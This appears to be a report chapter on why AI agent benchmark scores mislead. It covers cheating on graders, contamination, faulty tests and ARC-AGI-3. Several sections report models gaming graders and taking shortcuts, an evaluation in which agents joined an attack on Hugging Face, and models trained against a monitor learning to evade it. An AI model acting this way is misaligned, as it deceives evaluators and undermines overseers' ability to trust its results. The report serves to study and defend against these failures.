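METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it measures how long a task the model will complete in the way it was asked to. This suits an employer who would reject cheated work, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had tried. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less than Claude Mythos.

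Discarding the cheating runs measures how well the model does when it doesn't cheat. That is a fair estimate of its ability if it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. But models may cheat more when they are stuck, as Rogero suggests, in which case discarding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the model look too good. Discarding them also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

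A score that counts cheating as success measures how often the model can get the grader to accept its work. That may be useful to a designer who wants to know how well a benchmark resists attack. But it doesn't measure how much work the model can do, because tricking the grader might take only a few minutes on a task that takes a person a week.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

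Attempts to satisfy a grader can also harm people outside the evaluation. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Preventing and detecting shortcuts

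**Isolating the grader** is the most direct defence against interference. The evaluation harness can copy the finished work out of the agent's environment and grade it somewhere the agent has never had access to. Reference answers and hidden tests should stay there too. In the BenchJack experiments, the benchmarks that withstood new attacks after one repair tended to have strong isolation. But isolation doesn't stop an agent from guessing or from writing code that passes weak tests without solving the task. It also doesn't stop an agent that needs the internet for web research from finding answers published there.

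**Reading logs** can reveal the shortcuts that remain. People can't read thousands of long logs, so evaluators use language models to pick out the suspicious ones, but these models miss some shortcuts and flag some legitimate runs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve a shortcut, and the model catches 8 of them but also flags 3% of the legitimate runs. It will flag about 38 runs, of which about 30 are legitimate. A person who checks all 38 can clear the legitimate ones, but the two missed shortcuts will still count as successes.

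METR compared two ways of finding shortcuts in RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model: having a language model read the logs, and looking for implausibly high scores. Together they found five real cases. The language model missed one and the search for high scores missed two, and there may have been others that both missed. Both methods also raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to decide which runs a person should review.

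Human review also has limits. Telling a clever optimisation from a trick can require expert knowledge of the task, and some cases are ambiguous. On one programming task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as a shortcut but acknowledges that it's unclear whether searching for answers that don't exist is cheating. In the Hugging Face investigation, there were so many logs that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

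**Penalties** can apply to the score or to the model's training. Counting a detected shortcut as a failure removes its benefit on the leaderboard, but favors models whose shortcuts are harder to detect. It also doesn't train the model, since an evaluation score isn't a training reward.

Developers could penalise detected shortcuts during training, but METR warns that this may also teach a model to hide them. In experiments it cites, heavy training against a monitor led models to evade the monitor while still taking shortcuts. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and fixing them instead of penalising the model. This takes more work, but the monitor stays useful for finding other weaknesses.

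A fall in detected cheating doesn't necessarily mean that agents are cheating less. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

**Audits before release** let designers fix flaws before anyone publishes scores that depend on them. Wang and colleagues offer designers a checklist of 30 items. One of the simplest is to run an agent that submits empty answers. If it earns credit on any task, the grader is faulty. They also recommend reviewing each input to the grader and asking what would happen if the agent controlled it.

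An audit covers only the version of the benchmark the auditor examined and the attacks the auditor thought of. BenchJack's eight classes of flaws come from past incidents, and stronger models may find flaws that fit none of them. Scaffolds need checking too, as the tau-bench leak showed. An agent on the open internet may also find an answer that someone posted after the audit. Evaluators therefore still have to read logs after a benchmark is released, especially those of the highest-scoring runs.

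## How leaked, overused and faulty tests distort scores

An agent can avoid every shortcut and still get a misleading score because of the test itself. The model may have seen the tasks during training, developers may have tuned the agent to them, or the grader may be wrong. Each fault needs a different check:

| Fault | Effect on the score | How evaluators detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the tasks | Raises it | Ask the model to recite tasks, or compare its results on older and newer ones |
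| Developers tuned the agent to the tasks | Raises it | Test the agent on tasks its developers have never seen |
| The grader rejects correct work | Lowers it | Review failed runs, and submit a solution known to be right |
| The grader accepts incorrect work | Raises it | Review successful runs, and submit an empty answer |

### Tasks that leak into training data

Language models learn from internet text, which often includes public benchmarks and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. It is harder to notice than an agent looking up an answer during a run, because the log may not show it.

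Suppose a share *c* of the tasks leaked, and the model solves them with probability *q* instead of the probability *p* it would otherwise have had. The leak then adds

inflation = c × (q − p)

to the score. If 20% of the tasks leaked and their success rate rose from 60% to 90%, a model that should score 60% will score 66%. That puts it ahead of a rival that never saw the tasks and solves 64% of them.

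SWE-bench is especially exposed to leaks because its bug reports and repairs come from popular public projects. For a review published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the bug report, the human repair and the tests, and could use 15 turns to try different ways of getting each model to recall them. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and a further check excluded cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the human repair or exact details of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from only the task's identification number.

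OpenAI had already noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered or estimate how much this raised their scores. Its claim that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks therefore goes further than the evidence it published. A model may also have learned something useful from a task it can't recite.

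Comparing a model's scores on older and newer tasks gives a rough estimate of how much contamination raises its results. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks published before its training data ends and 58% of those published afterwards. The newer tasks may be harder, so the evaluator also tests an older model whose training data ends before either set was published. If that model scores 5 points lower on the newer tasks, contamination probably accounts for only about 7 points of the first model's 12-point drop.

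### Hold-outs and levels of generality

Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark without training the model on it. They might write instructions for particular tasks, or keep whichever changes raise the score on those tasks. This is a form of overfitting, where the agent does well on the known tasks but not on new ones. Kapoor and colleagues consider it a much more serious problem than contamination, because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so in principle a table of stored answers could score 100%.

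The standard defence is a hold-out, a set of test tasks that developers can't see. Suppose an agent solves 60% of 300 public tasks and 48% of 100 hold-out tasks of similar difficulty. The 12-point gap has a standard error of about 5.7 points (*z* = 2.1), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a hold-out becomes less useful each time developers see a score on it and adjust the agent in response, because they gradually tune the agent to the hold-out even if they never read its tasks.

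Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hold-out should differ from the known tasks. In *AI Agents That Matter*, they applied this rule to 17 agent benchmarks:

| What the benchmark measures | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as US school mathematics | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
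| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights | Samples that differ from the known ones, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as using the web | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | New domains | 0 of 2 |

An agent that can book a flight it hasn't seen before on a familiar website may fail when the airline moves a button. Testing it on a redesigned site would reveal this, but testing it on more flights on the same site wouldn't. Neither test would show whether it could cancel a hotel booking or fill in a tax form. SWE-bench held out projects that were new but similar to the known ones, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest holding out projects in languages other than Python.

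Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even though a benchmark could pass if its designers just said they intended to create a suitable hold-out. Seven had no hold-out and no stated plan for one. The researchers often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be, so some could arguably be classified differently. The survey also dates from 2024, so little can be inferred from it about newer benchmarks.

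### The STeP agent on WebArena

STeP, the leading agent on WebArena in 2024, shows why the type of hold-out matters. It completed 35.8% of the benchmark's web tasks, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points more than its nearest rival.

Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written set procedures, called policies, for the specific tasks in WebArena. Several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP's policy adds `/user/` and the person's name to the site's address, so the agent doesn't have to search the site for the profile. This works until the site changes the format of its addresses. As with the flight-booking agent described at the start, even rare failures add up when a task requires many policies.

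The approach made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to combine policies for tasks they knew in advance. A company that fills in the same forms on its own website every day might want this kind of agent. But a buyer who needs an agent for unfamiliar websites could easily mistake the 35.8% for the success rate to expect on those sites.

WebArena had no held-out test where such a buyer could have seen the problem. It could have tested STeP on redesigned copies of its websites, to see how the agent handled change, and on entirely new websites, where it had no prepared policies. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on new sites, but they didn't test this. They hold benchmark designers responsible, because designing a test that prevents such tuning is easier than inspecting every agent for it.

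### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

A hold-out doesn't help if the grader is wrong. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it chose 138 of the 500 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82:

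- In about 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the bug report. A repair that worked but used a different name would fail.
- In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the report hadn't mentioned. The human repair for one SymPy task fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.
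- About seven tasks had other faults.

OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500. Because it looked at failures, the audit was also more likely to catch tests that reject correct work than tests that accept incorrect work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the second fault, which found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

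OpenAI describes the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the Vals AI ranking, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. Claude may have guessed what the tests wanted from the style of the surrounding code, remembered the human fix from training or found a shortcut. We can't tell from the score which of these happened, which is a good reason not to treat the last few points on this benchmark as progress in programming.

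Epoch AI has been less consistent than OpenAI in its opinion of the benchmark. It called the error rate relatively low in an article on the skills the benchmark tests, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page.

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI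 estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

Some faults could lower scores, such as overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions. Others could raise them, because some tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them, so adding 30 points would not correct its score.

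In the AI Security Institute's experiment on spending caps, nearly all the failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The strict tests may help explain this, since a model whose correct repair fails a faulty test has no better answer to submit.

The estimate of 30% could be too low, because OpenAI didn't give the 445 unflagged tasks the same detailed review. It could also be too high if the engineers who reviewed the tasks were more willing to find fault with those a filter had already flagged. They had to form their own judgement before they saw the filter's analysis, which should reduce this bias. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have tested for the bias, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

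OpenAI also competes on both benchmarks it audited, so it has an incentive to discredit tests on which rivals do well. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that the second audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Still, anyone can check the examples because the tasks are public, and the February review reported contamination in OpenAI's own models as well as its competitors'. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' history. That supports the decision to stop using the benchmark, but not the 30% figure, since copying is a different problem from broken tasks.

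### The correction of FrontierMath

Errors can be just as common in tests that experts write from scratch. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these, the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12, leaving 338.

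Wrong answers in the key lower strong models' scores the most, as the grading errors on CORE-Bench did, and so narrow the gap between strong and weak models. The effect of a mistake in a problem's wording is harder to predict, because a model may answer the question as written or guess what the author meant.

In an earlier correction, in January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Each problem was worth about 2 points because Tier 4 then had only 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the old answers and found that five entries, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, were right. The other fault was in the problem statement, so Epoch had to run the models again. Two of the same five entries solved the corrected version and so gained credit for both problems, while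 many other entries gained nothing.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the June correction raised all scores but left the rankings broadly the same. This is the expected result if most of the errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, although a secondary account is weaker evidence than a full comparison from Epoch.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

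Designers could find many of these faults before release. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of problems, and turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is based on two requirements:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

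A task that is impossible or has a shortcut violates task validity, and a test that accepts a broken program violates outcome validity. If both kinds of validity hold, an agent passes a task if and only if it has the ability the task was meant to test.

The airline tasks in tau-bench violate both. In 38% of them, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In a few other tasks, the grader only checks the reply for certain text, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database.

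Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks with the checklist. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The researchers then measured the effect of several faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing can pass | 38 points too high |
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that prints the whole database can pass | 40 points too high |
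| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can interfere with the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching is too loose and nobody validated the judging model | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

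The figures for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer show how much an agent could score without doing the work, but published scores may not be inflated by that much. In tau-bench, for example, an agent that reads the airline's rules and correctly refuses a request has earned its point. The OSWorld figure also looks like an upper limit. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), but an agent would lose the full 28 points only if it could have completed all 13.

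The checklist recommends several inexpensive checks. Designers can write a program that solves each task correctly and confirm that the grader accepts its solutions. They can also look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Designers should also keep a fixed copy of the environment instead of relying on live websites. If they can't remove a fault, they should publish an estimate of its effect. For eight of the ten benchmarks, the designers acknowledged no weaknesses.

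Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database log for a certain command but didn't check that it had run. For another, agents succeeded so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug and found a shortcut in the set-up. Correcting such faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

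Other designers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning models for scientific problems. The agent can't access the hold-out data, a separate agent calculates the score, and a third inspects the logs for attempts to game the evaluation. The paper names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. Designers benefit from applying the checklist to their own benchmarks, but they still need outside review because they can easily overlook their own mistakes.

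### Secret and public tests

Public tasks are easier for outsiders to review, but they can also leak into training data. Anyone could read SWE-bench's tests, so outsiders could find the benchmark's faults, but models could also memorise its repairs. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, which protects the rest from leaking but prevents most mathematicians from checking them. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, so some errors may have survived for over a year and a half.

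When a test is secret, it also matters who has access to it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owns them. OpenAI can see these problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement, and Epoch has acknowledged it should have been more open with them.

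Access to the solutions isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, and Epoch can use the hold-out to look for an unfair advantage. But 50 problems are too few to detect a small one. If a model scores around 50%, its results on the hold-out and on the other 250 problems would have to differ by about 15 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

**Semi-private sets** are a common compromise. The evaluator doesn't publish the tasks but sends them to commercial models through an API. This keeps the tasks off the internet, but the evaluator has to trust the company that runs the model not to keep them or train on them. To protect its data, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek's V3.2 model through another provider, Fireworks, instead of DeepSeek's own API. So many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch tested the model on a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers, which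 made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

Publishing a few sample tasks shows outsiders what the test is like, but not how many of the hidden tasks have errors. Even the samples may be wrong. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained a mistake until January 2026, and several models had given the correct answer to the question as written.

Evaluators can keep a test ahead of the training data by regularly replacing old tasks with ones that appeared after a model's training ended. This costs more and makes scores from different years harder to compare. If the best score falls from 60% to 50%, the new tasks may just be harder. Running some of the same agents on both sets can separate changes in difficulty from changes in the agents, if the old models are still available.

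FrontierMath Erdős doesn't need secrecy because it uses unsolved problems, which have no solutions to leak. It doesn't need an answer key either, because a computer checks the proofs. Once someone solves a problem, later models may learn the solution, so Epoch AI compares the date of each solution with the date when each model's training data ends. As of 29 October 2026, the training data of every model it had tested ended in June or earlier, before any of the 17 solutions. Future models may not pass this check, and the benchmark would then need new problems. The approach also works only where a computer can verify the answer, which rules out most office work.

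**Delayed release** keeps the tasks private until the benchmark is retired, then publishes them. Outsiders can then find the errors, but people may already have based years of decisions on the scores. An evaluator could instead publish a random fifth of the tasks each year and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate of the whole set early, while most of the current tasks stayed secret.

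Designers who want to publish everything can at least make accidental training less likely. OpenAI recommends protecting the files with a password and adding canary strings, which are unique text that developers can search for to exclude a document from training. A canary string works only if developers search for it, and someone who copies a task to another website may leave it out. OpenAI also recommends having experts write tasks privately and grade the results, as in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Experts can recognise a good solution that differs from the expected one, but paying them to grade every run is expensive.

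## When a higher score is evidence of more general ability

A benchmark with a correct grader and no leaked answers still measures only how often an agent completes that benchmark's tasks. Developers, journalists and forecasters often infer more from the score. For example, they may infer that an AI system can reason and plan in general because it does well on a task that people have to reason and plan to do. Whether that inference is justified depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures.

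### From a score to an ability

The argument usually goes like this:

1. People need general ability to do well on this test.
2. This system does well on the test.
3. So this system has general ability.

To conclude from a higher score that a machine has more general ability, we must also assume that it has no way of doing well that people lack. Someone who multiplies eight-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mental work too, but nobody concludes this about a calculator.

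A good score can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the system would be to get that score without general ability:

strength of evidence = chance of the score with general ability ÷ chance of the score without it.

Suppose you think a system has a 20% chance of having general ability. You also think a general system would pass the test 90% of the time and any other system 10% of the time. A pass is then nine times as likely with general ability as without it, and should raise your estimate from 20% to 69%. But if a developer could prepare a system without general ability so well that it would pass 60% of the time, a pass should raise your estimate to only 27%.

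A system might score highly on a benchmark without having general ability. In November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86 out of 100 on ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks meant to test abilities that a superintelligence would need. The best AI agent in the benchmark's paper scored 72.29 with full instructions on the method and 51.60 with only the goal and the data. Unizen's program used no language model to solve the tasks. It relied on mathematical models built for each one, ignored the instructions and cost about $0.20 to run on a laptop. The company scored its own results on public tasks, so the results need independent confirmation. Even if they hold up, they are weak evidence of how the program would do on a new task.

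Developers can also aim a model's training at the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple method in which a model invents tasks that resemble the test, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these tasks, the test's hidden tasks may be familiar to the model, even though none of them leaked. The foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, believes this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Both use puzzles with coloured grids. The foundation's prompt represents the colours as numbers, with no key to which number means which colour, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning. This is good evidence that the model had seen many such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

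A scaffold can supply part of the solution too. To demonstrate this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the 25 public games of its third benchmark by replaying human moves. A scaffold from Duke University, which lets a model write code to search through its earlier moves, is harder to judge. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the scaffold and 0.0% without it, but on another game it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concludes that such scaffolds don't transfer to games their designers haven't seen. However, it says the researchers worked with three other games, so the scaffold seems to have transferred to one new game and not to another.

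Finally, a test may sample too little. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the model came first on Artificial Analysis's "Intelligence Index", one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini led on four of the index's nine tests. It did worse at programming than Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, and worse at knowledge work than three other models. The lead was so small that a slightly different choice of tests could easily have changed the winner.

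### What counts as general intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued that skill at a task is not intelligence. A developer can get almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill,

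intelligence = average over tasks of (difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)).

Prior knowledge is whatever useful knowledge the system has before it starts a task. Experience is what it picks up through practice, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how much the task differs from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a game equally well, but one needs 100 moves and the other a million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A fair test must therefore control for both prior knowledge and experience. Chollet proposed using tasks that are new to the system and its developers, and that require only the basic knowledge people have from early childhood, such as knowing that objects persist.

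Other definitions focus on how many things a system can do at a human level. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by both performance and generality. A "competent" general system matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the standard at a well-educated adult and divides it into ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that matters in almost any job and that the total doesn't show.

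OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Puzzle scores are at best indirect evidence of that ability. OpenAI reported no result for its GPT-6 Astra model on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026).

These definitions treat cost differently. A system that cost a thousand times as much as the median professional would still meet the breadth standard if it matched that professional at everything. The economic definition doesn't mention price either, though price would largely decide whether anyone used the system for work. Chollet's measure of intelligence is efficiency. An agent that solves a game on its fiftieth attempt may have the required skill, but the 49 failures count as experience and lower its intelligence by his measure.

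However, Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of experience rather than money, and it leaves out computation, time and energy. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* takes a broader view of efficiency and plots scores against the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence involves solving problems efficiently and not just solving them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, also calls efficiency fundamental to measuring intelligence, but there efficiency means the number of actions a system needs in order to learn.

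### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this kind of efficiency. It contains 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act. They get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", to limit how much prior knowledge can help.

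Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted the game if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions, counting only people who completed the level. If there are two middle counts, the baseline is the higher one.

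If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, then

level score = (h ÷ a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that never completes it gets zero. Later levels count for more:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of level numbers.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its game score is 4.03 ÷ 15, or 27%, even though it completed 80% of the levels. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but a cap prevents it from making up for unfinished levels. The overall score is the average across games.

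Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can write any amount of text between moves without lowering its score, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computation it uses. An agent that learns by trying everything scores poorly, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the squared formula penalizes unguided exploration especially heavily.

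The best score in the April 2026 version of the foundation's paper was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. An agent that completed every level just within this limit would score 4%, so slowness alone cannot explain Opus's score. Opus completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

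The choice of baseline also affects the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%. At that time, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, which is usually a stricter standard.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Within a week, OpenAI responded that the test had put its model at a disadvantage because the official scaffold threw away the model's hidden reasoning after every move.

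OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings the company enabled. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. That is almost five times the earlier 7.8%, not three times as OpenAI's title says, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that scaffolds made for the benchmark were off limits, but general settings that any customer could use were acceptable if evaluators reported them along with the cost.

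When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down whatever it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

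| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there is presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may come from how the Provider Adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

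According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model works with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which is reasonable if deciding what to remember is part of intelligence. But human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, and the Provider Adapter supplies memory without supplying a strategy for the games. Astra's 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of what it can do on these games, and its 62.7% is the better figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. Many news reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and TNW admits it did too.

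Astra's efficiency makes some explanations other than general ability less likely. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It can't have done this by trying moves until something worked. The winning entry in a 2025 preview of the benchmark scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and relied on chance to find a solution. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even once the systems could solve the games, but Astra did not.

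Astra's notes also contain compact descriptions of each game, with the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the planned order of moves. This suggests that it worked out the rules. In a third scaffold, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no similar tools.

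Astra is still far less cost-efficient than people. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much. Someone who counts money as part of efficiency could accept the 99.9% score and still deny that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. It also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of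 the real world.

Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had described the abilities the benchmark requires, such as planning and coping with novelty, as the same ones real-world tasks require. The two statements are compatible if these abilities are necessary for real work but not sufficient. In that case, a low score is stronger evidence against general ability than a high score is for it.

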